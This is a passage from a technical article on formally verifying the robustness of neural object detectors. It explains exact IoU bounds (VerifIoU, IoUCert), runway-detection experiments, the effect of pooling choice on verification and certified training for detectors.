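In the example, the predicted box and the shared region both have an area between 8 · 8 = 64 and 10 · 10 = 100. The lower bound is 64/(100 + 100 − 64) = 64/136 = 0.47, so the proof fails at the usual threshold of 0.5. The upper bound is 100/64 = 1.56, which is useless because IoU cannot exceed 1.

Interval arithmetic loses precision here for the same reason as in the steering example. A shared area of 64 requires the smallest predicted box and a predicted area of 100 requires the largest, so the two cannot occur together. If the errors go outwards instead, with left and top edges between −1 and 0 and right and bottom edges between 10 and 11, the shared area is always 100. The naive lower bound is then 100/144 = 0.69, which is exact. Interval arithmetic therefore gives its loosest bounds when the predicted box may be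 too small.

### The exact bound

The second bound, Optimal IoU, relies on how the IoU changes when one edge moves and the other three stay still. Take the right edge, z₂, and suppose that the boxes overlap. Let H be the height of the predicted box, and let w and h be the width and height of the shared region, so that I = w · h. By the quotient rule, the derivative of the IoU with respect to z₂ has the same sign as

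(A + G) · (rate of change of I) − I · (rate of change of A).

If the right edge lies beyond the true one, each pixel it moves further out adds H to the predicted area and nothing to the shared area. The expression then equals −I · H, which is negative, so the IoU falls.

If the right edge lies short of the true one, moving it outwards adds H to the predicted area and h to the shared area. The expression becomes

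(A + G) · h − w · h · H = h · (A + G − w · H).

The shared region is no wider than the predicted box, so w · H is at most A. The expression is therefore at least h · G, which is positive. So the IoU rises until the right edge reaches its true position and then falls, wherever the other edges are. The same argument works for the other three edges.

The best box follows at once. Each edge should lie as close to its true position as its interval permits:

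zᵢ = min(max(gᵢ, lᵢ), uᵢ).

The lowest IoU in the set is reached by a box with every edge at an end of its interval. When one edge moves and the other three stay fixed, the IoU rises to a single peak and then falls, so its lowest value on the interval is at one of the two ends. Starting from any box in the set, we can therefore move each edge in turn to the end that gives the lower IoU, and the IoU never rises. There are only 2⁴ = 16 boxes with every edge at an end, called vertices, so computing the IoU of each one gives the exact minimum.

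The worse end of each interval cannot always be picked in advance when the true position lies inside the interval, because it can depend on the other edges. Suppose the true box runs horizontally from 0 to 10, and the predicted box matches it vertically and has its left edge between −3 and 2. If the predicted right edge is at 10, the worse left edge is −3, which gives an IoU of 10/13 = 0.77, compared with 0.80 at 2. If the right edge is at 5, the worse left edge is 2, which gives an IoU of 0.30, compared with 0.38 at −3.

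In the running example, the worst vertex is the box from 1 to 9 in both directions. It lies inside the true box, so the IoU is 64/100 = 0.64 and the proof succeeds at a threshold of 0.5. With errors of this kind, the exact bound stays above 0.5 until each edge can be 1.46 pixels too far inside, while the naive bound falls below 0.5 at 0.92 pixels. The exact bound also proves robustness in the case from the previous section where interval arithmetic could not verify the 0.6 threshold, because the worst vertex gives the true minimum of 0.62.

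If the intervals for the left and right edges overlap, the set includes boxes with zero or negative width. The area formula then gives meaningless results, since a box with a width of −1 and a height of −1 would have an area of 1. VerifIoU sets the lower bound to 0 whenever the intervals overlap in this way.

### Digits and runways

Cohen and colleagues tested both bounds on 40 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and 40 images from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a dataset for vision-based landing. LARD contains aerial views from Google Earth, each with one runway. The runway can be tiny because many views were taken far from the airport, and this makes the dataset hard to use with verifiers that need small images. For example, Brückner and colleagues cropped the images for their 64 × 64 pixel detector so that every runway measured at least 10 pixels.

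Cohen and colleagues tested small convolutional networks whose four outputs are the edges of a single box. They perturbed the images with white noise (a separate change to each pixel, up to a limit), brightness and contrast. They report certified box accuracy, the percentage of boxes with a proven IoU of at least 0.5. To bound the edges, they tried IBP, CROWN and CROWN-IBP, a hybrid that takes less computation than CROWN because it uses intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds only for the output.

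With plain IBP, not a single box passed. The table shows some of the results for the other two methods, in percent.

| Perturbation | Images | Size | CROWN-IBP, naive | CROWN-IBP, exact | CROWN, naive | CROWN, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | digits | 0.0002 | 76.9 | 100 | 97.4 | 100 |
| White noise | digits | 0.0004 | 0 | 35.9 | 0 | 66.6 |
| White noise | runways | 0.0004 | 0 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 97.2 |
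| White noise | runways | 0.0008 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Brightness | digits | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 17.9 | 92.3 |
| Brightness | runways | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 77.8 | 94.4 |
| Brightness | runways | 0.008 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| Contrast | runways | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 69.1 | 82.5 |
| Contrast | runways | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 13.4 | 38.1 |

The exact IoU bound and the stronger verifier both matter. For runways with white noise of 0.0004, the exact bound with the weaker verifier certifies 8.3% of boxes, the naive IoU bound with the stronger verifier certifies 25%, and the exact bound with the stronger verifier certifies 97.2%. Computing the exact bound takes negligible time compared with bounding the network, even with 16 evaluations of the IoU.

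The perturbations are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, white noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of one grey level, and a brightness change of 0.004 is about one grey level. The runway network tolerates about ten times as much brightness change as white noise at a similar certified rate, which is unsurprising because the set of brightness changes is far smaller than the set of white-noise perturbations.

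The samples are also small, and their sizes seem to vary. The white-noise and brightness rates for runways match fractions of 36 images, not 40 (97.2% is 35 out of 36), while the contrast rates match fractions of 97. Cohen and colleagues may have dropped some images and added others, so a difference of a few points between rows means little. But the gaps between the naive and exact bounds are too large to be due to sampling.

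Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, who proposed the extra IoU layers, regard VerifIoU as the closest work to their own. In *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (2024), they report that their complete method settles many more queries than methods based on IBP. But a complete method can also split a query or settle it with a counterexample, so this comparison is not a fair test of the two ways of handling the IoU. Brückner and colleagues have since used VerifIoU's bound inside branch and bound as well.

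### Distant runways

Cohen and colleagues also evaluated the network along a landing approach with brightness changes of up to 0.002. The lower bounds on the IoU were worst far from the runway, where one fell to 0.34. They conclude that the network is unstable at long range and suggest a separate safety mechanism or certified training.

Part of this effect comes from the IoU itself. If every predicted edge can be up to 1 pixel too far inside, the IoU is at least 0.90 for a square runway box 40 pixels wide, 0.64 for one 10 pixels wide, and 0.36 for one 5 pixels wide. A detector with the same pixel error at every distance would therefore lose its certificate as the runway shrinks. A lower bound of 0.34 also doesn't prove that the network is unstable, since CROWN's edge intervals may be too wide.

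Cohen and colleagues also leave open at what distance from the runway the detection should be stable, and with what IoU threshold. The threshold of 0.5 comes from object detection conventions, not from what landing an aircraft requires, and a box that covers only the left half of the runway has an IoU of exactly 0.5.

In a landing system designed by the company Daedalean, a detector draws a box around the runway, the system crops the image around the box, and a second network locates the runway's four corners in the crop. Cohen and colleagues combine their detector results with another group's verification of a network for the second stage by taking the smaller of the two tolerated perturbations. For white noise, the detector tolerates 0.0002 and the second network 0.00000001, so the combined figure is 0.00000001. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds away such a small change to any pixel above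 a quarter of full brightness.

Cohen and colleagues call this combination naive, and it also has a logical gap. A perturbation can move the detector's box, which changes the crop the second network receives. An IoU of at least 0.5 allows many different crops, including some that cut off part of the runway, and a proof for the second network on one fixed crop does not cover the others. A sound combination would have to verify the second network for every crop the first stage can produce.

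### When the object moves

VerifIoU compares all predicted boxes with one fixed true box. This suits changes in noise, brightness and contrast, which leave the object where it is. Rossetti points out that it does not suit rotations, shifts or changes of scale. Suppose the camera moves so that a 10-pixel-wide object appears 2 pixels further right. A perfect detector moves its box by 2 pixels and gets an IoU of 8/12 ≈ 0.67 with the old true box, while a detector that leaves its box in place gets 1.

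The true box would have to move with the image. This is easy for a shift, but a rotated runway no longer fills an upright rectangle. Rossetti suggests a tilted box, a polygon or a pixel mask as the reference, each of which would need new bounds on the overlap.

Verifiers can already handle geometric changes for classifiers, which have no true box that moves with the image. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), a later paper by several of VerifIoU's authors, introduces Super-DeepG, which certifies classifiers against rotation, scaling and shearing. On one set of small colour photographs rotated by up to 10 degrees, it certified 65% of images, the same share as its predecessor DeepG, and ran about 300 times faster.

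*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) applies this kind of verification to LARD, but reduces detection to a yes-or-no question. It shrinks the images to 32 × 32 pixels and trains a classifier to distinguish images with a runway of more than 25 pixels from those with a runway smaller than one pixel. It leaves out the images in between, which include many of the distant runways for which Cohen and colleagues obtained the weakest bounds.

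### From one box to a grid

The networks that Cohen and colleagues verified have no grid, anchors or confidence score. They always output exactly one box, so they cannot miss a runway or report two, and cannot indicate that no runway is in view. Brückner and colleagues call such networks toy models.

The IoU bound would work for any candidate box of a YOLO detector. It applies to the reported box only if the candidate with the highest confidence on the original image also has the highest confidence on every perturbed image. Suppose candidate A has a confidence between 0.70 and 0.85 and a proven IoU of at least 0.64, while candidate B has a confidence between 0.60 and 0.75 and may miss the object altogether. On a perturbed image where A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.74, the detector reports B, and the bound for A doesn't cover it. A verifier must either rule out such images or certify B as well.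 Cohen and colleagues leave YOLO models and NMS to future work.

Corner intervals are also poorly suited to detectors that decode a centre and a size. VerifIoU's minimum is exact for the boxes that the intervals allow, but these may include boxes that the network cannot produce. In the decoding example from the first section, the centre lies between 200 and 216 and the width between 90 and 102. If the true box runs from 176 to 272 and the predicted box matches it vertically, VerifIoU finds a minimum IoU of 0.56, for a box with both edges at their lower limits, 149 and 245. That box has its centre at 197, outside the permitted range. The minimum among boxes that the detector can produce is 0.59, which IoUCert obtains by keeping the limits on centre and size.

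## Verifying SSD and YOLO with anchors: IoUCert

A YOLO or SSD detector selects the box it reports from many candidates, and a perturbation can change which one it selects. IoUCert, which Brückner and colleagues published in March 2026, accounts for this in images that contain a single object. It also bounds the IoU using limits on a box's centre and size, without first converting them into separate limits on the edges.

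Brückner and colleagues built IoUCert on Venus, an existing branch-and-bound verifier. They reused the verification competition's YOLOv2 network but wrote their own queries, because they found that the competition's covered specific anchor boxes and class predictions, not the detector as a whole. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's new specification format can express nonlinear operations, which are needed to compute IoU, but the 2026 round kept the old property.

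### Which box can win

IoUCert assumes that the detector reports only the candidate box with the highest score. The detector is robust on an image if, for every image in the perturbation set, the reported box has the right class, a score at or above a score threshold, and an IoU with the true box at or above an IoU threshold. The verifier checks this in four steps:

1. Propagate bounds through the network to get a lower and an upper limit for every raw output of every candidate box.
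2. Find the highest lower limit on any box's score. Keep every box whose upper limit reaches this value, and drop the rest.
3. For each box that remains, bound the IoU with the true box and check the class.
4. Return "robust" if all the remaining boxes meet the IoU threshold and have the right class, and the highest lower limit meets the score threshold. Return "non-robust" if the bounds show that every image in the set fails. Otherwise return "unknown".

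In the example from the previous section, box A scores between 0.70 and 0.85 and box B between 0.60 and 0.75. Suppose that a third box, C, scores between 0.10 and 0.40. The highest lower limit is A's, at 0.70, so C can never win, but B might because its score can reach 0.75. If the IoU lies between 0.64 and 0.90 for A and between 0.20 and 0.55 for B, the IoU of the reported box lies between 0.20 and 0.90. This range extends to both sides of an IoU threshold of 0.5, so the answer is "unknown".

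Branch and bound then splits the query. Suppose the perturbation is a brightness change with one parameter t between 0 and 1, A scores 0.85 − 0.15t, and B scores 0.75 − 0.15t. A always leads by 0.10, although the two score ranges overlap. For t up to 0.5, A scores at least 0.775 and B at most 0.75, so the verifier drops B. For t above 0.5, A scores at least 0.70 and B at most 0.675, so the verifier drops B there too. The whole range is robust because both halves are.

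A verifier could also avoid this split by bounding the difference between the two scores, as verifiers do for classifiers. IoUCert's final step receives only a separate interval for each output, so it relies on splitting to recover how the outputs are related.

The "non-robust" answer requires that no image in the region passes, for example because the highest possible IoU of any remaining box is below the threshold. This rarely holds for the full perturbation set, which includes the original image. But once branch and bound isolates a small region where it does hold, any image in that region is a counterexample.

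When very loose bounds leave dozens of candidate boxes, a proof is unlikely, so the verifier can skip the IoU calculation and split immediately.

### From offsets to centre and size

Each of the four decoding formulas is strictly increasing and converts one offset into a centre coordinate, a width or a height. Applying a formula to the two ends of an offset interval therefore gives the exact limits on the decoded value.

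The formulas are also one-to-one, so every number within these limits comes from exactly one offset in the interval. The limits on centre and size therefore describe exactly the same boxes as the offset intervals, and the verifier does not have to bound the exponential or the sigmoid with straight lines.

The same argument covers all three detector families. In SSD, with an anchor centred at p_x and p_w wide, and with fixed positive constants v₁ and v₂, the formulas are

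centre x = p_x + v₁ · p_w · o_x

width = p_w · exp(v₂ · o_w).

In the YOLOv3 version that Brückner and colleagues use, they are

centre x = (2σ(o_x) − 0.5 + c_x) · s

width = (2σ(o_w))² · a_w · s.

In YOLOv3, a box's centre can lie up to half a cell outside the cell that produced it. This helps with objects near a cell border, where the older formula needs extreme offsets. It also means that the cell indicates the object's location less precisely than in YOLOv2.

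The IoU formula uses edges, so the limits have to apply to edges as well. Let z₀ be the left edge and z₂ the right edge. The centre is (z₀ + z₂)/2 and the width is z₂ − z₀, which gives

2 · lowest centre ≤ z₀ + z₂ ≤ 2 · highest centre

lowest width ≤ z₂ − z₀ ≤ highest width.

The same kind of limits apply to the top and bottom edges. On a graph with z₀ on one axis and z₂ on the other, the permitted pairs form a rectangle turned by 45 degrees. The corner intervals of *VerifIoU* correspond to the smallest upright rectangle around it, which has at least twice the area. Since this is true both horizontally and vertically, at least three quarters of the set described by the corner intervals consists of boxes that violate the offset limits.

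### A worked example

Let the true box be 10 × 10 pixels and centred at (10, 10), so it runs from 5 to 15 in both directions. Suppose the verifier has shown that the predicted box has its centre within 1 pixel of the true centre on each axis, and a width and height between 8 and 12 pixels.

The left edge is the centre minus half the width, so it ranges from 9 − 6 = 3 to 11 − 4 = 7. The right edge ranges from 9 + 4 = 13 to 11 + 6 = 17. With independent corner intervals, the worst box runs from 7 to 13 in both directions. This 6 × 6 box lies inside the true box, so its IoU is 36/100 = 0.36.

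No such box can occur, since the width is at least 8. A left edge of 7 requires a centre of 11, while a right edge of 13 requires a centre of 9. The worst case under the limits on centre and size is an 8 × 8 box. It stays inside the true box for every permitted centre, so its IoU is 64/100 = 0.64. The largest permitted box, 12 × 12 with its centre at (9, 9), covers the whole true box and has an IoU of 100/144 = 0.69. At a threshold of 0.5, the proof succeeds with the limits on centre and size but fails with the corner intervals.

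### Why 169 points are enough

VerifIoU finds its minimum by checking 16 vertices, because each edge can move independently. Here the edges constrain each other, so the search has to check more points.

The IoU still falls whenever one edge moves away from its true position while the other three stay fixed. If a pair (z₀, z₂) lies inside the tilted rectangle, at least one edge can move further from its true position without breaking a limit, so the lowest IoU lies on the rectangle's border. Both edges move at once along the border, where the box slides at a fixed width on two sides and grows or shrinks around a fixed centre on the other two.

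Brückner and colleagues calculate how the IoU changes along each side. They cut the side wherever an edge of the box crosses its true position and show that, on each piece, the slope of the IoU is either zero everywhere or zero nowhere. The IoU therefore reaches its minimum at an end of each piece, since it is either constant or has no minimum in the middle. In the worked example, the side where the width is 8 has zero slope because the box slides within the true one without changing the overlap.

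Only a few pairs are left to check for the horizontal direction:

- the 4 corners of the tilted rectangle,
- the 8 points where the lines z₀ = g₀ and z₂ = g₂ meet the lines along its four sides, where g₀ and g₂ are the true edges,
- the pair (g₀, g₂) itself, which gives the highest IoU if the limits permit it.

That makes 13 pairs. The vertical direction has another 13, and combining them gives 13 × 13 = 169 boxes for every detector and anchor. The verifier discards those that break a limit or have a negative size, computes the IoU of the rest, and takes the lowest and highest values.

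The resulting bounds are optimal for the given offset intervals, but the intervals may be loose. The network computes all four offsets of a box from the same features, so some combinations within the intervals may never occur. For example, every perturbation that moves a box to the right might also widen it. The 169 points do not reflect such dependencies.

### The activation function in YOLOv3

YOLOv3 uses LeakyReLU instead of ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor a, such as 0.1. A verifier encloses LeakyReLU between two lines, as it does ReLU. If the input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line joins the function's values at l and u, and the lower line passes through the origin with any slope from a to 1.

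An earlier verifier always used the slope a. Brückner and colleagues choose the slope that minimises the area between the two lines, which is a if u is smaller than |l| and 1 otherwise. For a = 0.1 and inputs between −2 and 5, using slope 1 instead of 0.1 reduces the area by 60%, from 15.75 to 6.3.

Minimizing the area at one neuron does not guarantee the tightest bound at the output. In the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the input of the second term runs from −2 to 1. The area rule therefore gives a slope of 0 and an upper bound of 2, while a slope of 2/3 lowers the bound to 4/3. IoUCert can also adjust the slopes by gradient descent, starting from those given by the area rule.

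### Detectors and results

The SSD has 11.3 million parameters and works on 128 × 128 pixel images from LARD, the runway dataset. The two YOLOv3-tiny networks have 8.7 million parameters each and also detect runways, one at 64 × 64 pixels and the other at 128 × 128. Each predicts on two grids with three anchors per cell, which gives 60 candidate boxes at the lower resolution and 240 at the higher. The competition's YOLOv2 network detects everyday objects.

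For each network, Brückner and colleagues selected 50 single-object images. For the runway detectors, they chose these at random from the images the detector handled correctly. They tested changes in brightness and contrast and, for YOLOv3 only, motion blur with a five-pixel kernel. Each query had a time limit of 30 minutes on a desktop machine with one high-end graphics card. The table shows the number of images, out of 50, on which the verifier proved the network robust to perturbations up to each size.

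| Detector | Perturbation | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 128 × 128 | Brightness | 48 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| SSD, 128 × 128 | Contrast | 49 | 42 | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| YOLOv2, 52 × 52 | Brightness | 50 | 47 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| YOLOv2, 52 × 52 | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 48 | 36 | 0 |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | Brightness | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 28 |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 0 |
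| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | Horizontal blur | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | Brightness | 50 | 50 | 42 | 40 | 12 |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 43 | 40 | 0 |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | Horizontal blur | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

Across all sizes, and including three other blur directions, these networks were tested with 5,600 queries. Only three timed out, all for the SSD at a brightness change of 0.5. In nearly every other case without a proof, the verifier found an actual detector failure. The number of proofs in these tests was therefore limited by the detectors' robustness, not the verifier's strength. With 50 images per row, a detector with a perfect score could still fail on about 6% of similar images.

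Verification takes longer on the larger networks. At a brightness change of 0.1, the average query took 24 seconds for YOLOv2, 191 seconds for the larger YOLOv3 and 731 seconds for the SSD. Very large perturbations are quick to settle because counterexamples are easy to find, and at 1.0 the average SSD query took only 6 seconds.

The higher-resolution YOLOv3 network is much more accurate, with a mean average precision (the standard accuracy score for detectors) of 98.8% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 86.6% for the lower-resolution one. Brückner and colleagues observe that it is also more vulnerable to perturbations. Their figures support this for brightness and contrast, but not for blur, where neither network is consistently more robust. A five-pixel blur also covers a smaller share of a larger image.

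The verifier proved robustness for 28 images at a brightness perturbation of 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 1 to every pixel would turn a real photograph completely white, and no detector could find a runway in it. The perturbation therefore presumably adds its constant without cutting off values at white, which preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels. If so, the proofs don't cover overexposure, which destroys these differences. Under contrast perturbations, the smaller YOLOv3 falls from 49 proofs at 0.8 to none at 1.0, as one would expect if the contrast factor reaches zero there and leaves a uniform image.

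### Tighter bounds, the same run time

To isolate the effect of the new IoU bounds, Brückner and colleagues put the bounding method of *VerifIoU* into their own verifier and ran the same queries on the SSD and YOLOv2. In a test on the SSD, the new IoU intervals were 51% to 65% narrower on average. The total run time barely changed, ranging from 5.4% shorter to 4.8% longer for queries that were not trivial to refute.

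The paper explains this with a simple cost model. Suppose the looser method explores n branches and the tighter one avoids s of them. The time saved is

s · (cost of a branch with the tighter method) − n · (extra cost of the tighter method per branch).

If the tighter calculation makes every branch 5% slower, it must eliminate nearly 5% of the branches to keep the total time the same. For the SSD at a brightness change of 0.05, the tighter calculation reduced the number of branches from 1,236 to 1,192, or 3.6%, and the average query time rose from 390 to 405 seconds.

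The extra computation cannot fully explain this, because it sometimes adds almost no time. At a brightness change of 0.5, both methods explored 622 branches and took the same time to within a hundredth of a second. The main reason is that the tighter bounds avoid few branches, at most about 14% and usually less than 4%.

The worked example shows that much tighter bounds may save little work. The corner intervals give an IoU between 0.36 and 1, while the limits on centre and size give 0.64 to 1, which is 44% narrower. Suppose one split halves the uncertainty, so that the centre lies within 0.5 pixels and the sizes lie between 9 and 11. The lower bounds rise to 0.64 and 0.81. The tighter interval is now 47% narrower, but both methods prove that the IoU exceeds 0.5. A tighter bound saves work only in the few branches where it passes the threshold and the looser one does not.

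The measured reduction in branches is smaller than it would be if every query saved even one split. Many splits probably establish which box wins or whether its score stays above the threshold, and a better IoU bound does not help with either.

Brückner and colleagues conclude that verification works well with either bounding method. Their success on real detector architectures therefore comes more from selecting possible winners and from branch and bound than from the optimal IoU bounds. Tighter bounds should matter more when splitting takes too much computation to make up for loose ones, but the experiments do not include such a case.

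### Average pooling instead of max pooling

The choice of pooling layer mattered far more. Pooling layers shrink the grid by replacing each small window of numbers with one number. SSD and YOLOv3 normally use max pooling, which keeps the largest number in the window. Brückner and colleagues trained their networks with average pooling instead.

An average is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so linear bounds pass through it without loss. A maximum is not linear, since max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q), and it behaves like an unstable ReLU when the bounds do not determine which number is larger. A window of 2 × 2 numbers needs three such comparisons, and each can loosen the bounds.

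To measure the effect, they trained a second 64 × 64 YOLOv3 with max pooling. Its verification results were very different from the first model's, but its accuracy was slightly higher, at 86.9% compared with 86.6% for an IoU threshold of 0.5, and 41.7% compared with 40.9% averaged over stricter thresholds.

| Perturbation | Average pooling: proved | Mean time | Max pooling: proved | Timeouts | Mean time |
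|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 0.1 | 50 | 20 s | 41 | 9 | 970 s |
| Brightness, 0.3 | 50 | 56 s | 15 | 33 | 1,602 s |
| Contrast, 0.3 | 50 | 39 s | 6 | 44 | 1,751 s |
| Horizontal blur, 0.3 | 50 | 17 s | 50 | 0 | 347 s |

Most of the cases without a proof are timeouts, so these figures do not show that max pooling makes a detector less robust. The two networks have similar numbers of counterexamples when perturbations are large enough to make counterexamples common. At a brightness change of 1.0, the verifier found 22 counterexamples for the network with average pooling and 23 for the one with max pooling.

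Someone who already has a trained detector with max pooling therefore can't get the good results without retraining it. The loss of accuracy was small on this task, which has only one class and one object per image. The ablation does not test whether the loss stays small for a detector with many classes and crowded scenes.

### Does keeping only the top box lose anything?

SSD and YOLO normally report every box that passes the score threshold and remains after NMS. IoUCert keeps only the highest-scoring box. Brückner and colleagues say that this loses no generality for images with one object, but their proof supports a weaker statement.

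They call an output correct if it contains as many boxes as there are objects and each object has a matching box of the right class. With one object, the normal detector must report exactly one box, and that box must match. NMS never deletes the highest-scoring box, so if the normal output is correct, its only box is the highest-scoring one, which must therefore be correct.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose the top box fits the runway with a score of 0.80, and another box marks a nearby road as a runway with a score of 0.30. The second box passes these detectors' score threshold of 0.15, and NMS keeps it because it does not overlap the first. The normal detector then reports two runways, which is wrong by the paper's definition. IoUCert checks only the top box, so the image can pass. In its proof, IoUCert mentions the case where the normal output is wrong and the top box is right, but treats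 it as harmless because the simplified detector is at least as accurate.

IoUCert's counterexamples carry over to the normal detector, because if the top box is wrong for some perturbed image, the normal output is wrong as well. Its proofs do not carry over, because they show only that the best detection stays correct, and the detector may still report other boxes.

The gap matters less if the system uses only one box. A landing aid that expects one runway could discard all boxes but the top one, and the certificate would then apply to the detector as deployed. The gap matters more for a car that brakes for every reported pedestrian, because a false second box could make it brake for someone who isn't there.

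Part of the gap would be easy to close. The verifier already has an upper limit on every box's score, so it can check whether all the other boxes stay below the score threshold. If they do, the normal detector reports only one box. But several boxes around the runway may exceed a threshold as low as 0.15. The verifier would then have to show that NMS always deletes the extra boxes, which requires a lower bound on their overlap with the winning box. IoUCert's 169 points apply only when one of the two boxes is fixed, and here both can move.

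Verification is even further from handling images with several objects, because a single reported box can match only one of them. For an image with no objects, it must instead prove that every score stays below the threshold.

### One parameter at a time

Each perturbation in these experiments has a single free parameter, so the verifier can split that parameter's range finely. For the SSD at a brightness change of 0.1, it used about 40 branches per image, if the reported counts are totals for all 50 images, as they appear to be. If every pixel could change separately, the verifier would have to split on neurons instead, which may take far more branches.

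Brückner and colleagues report no results for pixelwise noise, so the experiments do not show whether IoUCert could prove anything useful against it. The brightness and contrast results are a poor guide to how it would perform on noise. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) found its classifier considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast, and the runway networks in VerifIoU showed the same pattern.

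Even among lighting changes, the certificates cover only a narrow set. Separate proofs for brightness and contrast do not cover an image in which both change. A brightness proof also does not cover a shadow across half the runway, because the two halves change by different amounts. Adding more parameters to the network's input is easy, but the number of queries grows quickly. Cutting one parameter's range into 20 pieces gives 20 queries, while cutting three ranges the same way gives 8,000.

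*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) tests SSD detectors on runway images against pixelwise changes limited in Euclidean distance, but provides no certificates. It makes the detector less sensitive by replacing most of its layers with ones that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. This limits how far the class scores can move, but the layers that output the box offsets remain unconstrained. The paper names box regression, IoU matching and NMS as the obstacles to a guarantee. IoUCert offers a way to handle box regression and the IoU once the offsets have bounds, so a guarantee against pixelwise changes still needs tight bounds on the offsets and a treatment of NMS.

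## Training detectors whose per-cell bounds stay tight

IoUCert uses splitting to compensate for loose bounds in a network that is already trained. Certified training instead adjusts the weights until even bounds that take little compute are tight enough to prove robustness without splitting.

### Why the bounds widen

IBP multiplies radii by the absolute values of the weights, so effects that cancel in the network add up in the bounds. For example, a convolutional layer with a 3 × 3 window across 64 channels computes each output from 576 inputs. Under a common initialisation, its weights are random, with an average absolute value of about 0.047. Positive and negative contributions largely cancel, so signals of size 1 keep roughly that size from layer to layer. Radii can't cancel, so they grow by a factor of 576 × 0.047 = 27, which the ReLU that follows roughly halves. A change of one grey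 level (0.004) becomes a radius of about 0.05 after one layer, 0.7 after two and 10 after three, which is ten times the size of the signals. Most detectors have many more layers.

Ordinary training does not tighten the bounds. Its loss depends only on the outputs for unperturbed images, so large weights of opposite sign do not increase it as long as their effects cancel. Linear relaxation preserves some of the cancellation but loses more of it at every unstable neuron.

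### Penalising the worst case

Certified training computes the loss from the lowest margins the bounds allow, not from the margins on the original image. With two classes and a margin m, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose the margin is 3 on the original image, but its IBP lower bound is −2. The ordinary loss is 0.05, which leaves ordinary training almost nothing to improve, while the worst-case loss, computed at −2, is 2.13.

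A single linear layer shows how this affects the weights. If the margin is w·x + b and each pixel may change by at most ε, the lowest margin is

w·x + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

Minimising the worst-case loss therefore shrinks each weight towards zero unless the weight adds more to the margin than it subtracts through the last term. In a deep network, IBP subtracts similar terms at every layer. The ℓ1 penalty in the competition's YOLO network has a related effect, but it penalises all weights at the same rate, while the worst-case loss penalises each weight according to how much it widens the final bound.

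Training against the full ε from the start is unstable because the initial bounds are so wide. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues first addressed this by gradually raising ε over hundreds of passes through the training data while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss. More recent methods soften the worst-case loss. SABR finds an adversarial example and propagates only a small box around it, while MTL-IBP averages the worst-case loss with the loss on an adversarial example. SABR's loss is unsound because it ignores part of the perturbation set, but the certificates remain valid because a sound verifier produces them after training.

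All these methods have settings that trade accuracy on clean images for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 configurations of each method on each benchmark and found that no method was best throughout. For pixelwise changes of 8/255 on small colour photographs, plain IBP training from 2018 still gave some of the best trade-offs. They also found that tuning these settings on the test images, a common practice, overstates the results. Their networks are small classifiers, so the results are weak evidence of how well the methods scale to detectors.

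A detector needs a worst-case loss for each kind of output. For the confidence score, the loss should use the lower bound where there is an object and the upper bound where there is none. For the class, it can use the lowest margins, as in a classifier. For the offsets, it can penalise any part of an interval that lies outside a tolerance around the correct value.

A tolerance on each offset can guarantee a minimum IoU. For example, the correct offsets for the 96 × 64 pixel YOLOv2 box from the first section are all zero. If every predicted offset stays within δ of zero, the width and height are correct to within a factor of e^δ, and the centre moves by at most δ/4 of a cell because the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4. For moderate δ, the worst box is too small in both directions or too large in both, and its IoU is e^(−2δ). A tolerance of 0.34 guarantees an IoU above 0.5, and a tolerance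 of 0.14 guarantees one above 0.75. The training loss can therefore penalise each offset separately without bounding the IoU.

### A tolerance for every cell

Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, designed a loss of this kind for PIXOR, a single-stage detector that finds cars in lidar scans. A lidar measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points in space. PIXOR converts the cloud into a map seen from above, with output cells of 40 × 40 centimetres. It has no anchors. For each cell, the network outputs seven numbers:

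- the probability that there is a car,
- the cosine and sine of the car's heading,
- two displacements from the centre of the cell to the centre of the car,
- the logarithms of the car's width and length.

Cheng distinguishes a critical area close to the vehicle, where a missed car is an immediate danger, from the area beyond it. In the experiments, the critical area measures 30 × 30 metres and contains 5,625 cells. Cheng's method gives this area its own copy of the network's last layers and retrains only that copy, so the earlier layers and the predictions for distant cells don't change.

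During this retraining, the network computes a lower and an upper limit for each of the seven numbers. Let τ be the probability threshold and δ_k the tolerance for number k. In a cell with a car, the robust loss is the sum of

- the amount by which the lower limit of the probability falls short of τ,
- for each of the other six numbers, the average distance of its two limits from the range label ± δ_k, where a limit inside the range counts as zero.

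In an empty cell, the first term is instead the amount by which the probability's upper bound exceeds τ. Cheng describes no other requirement for an empty cell, but the printed formula also adds the other six terms.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the lower bound on the probability is 0.46. This shortfall adds 0.04 to the cell's loss. If the correct displacement is 0.30 metres with a tolerance of 0.05, the permitted range is 0.25 to 0.35. An interval from 0.27 to 0.39 has one end inside this range and the other 0.04 outside it, so it adds 0.02. If the cell's other bounds are within their limits, its total loss is 0.06.

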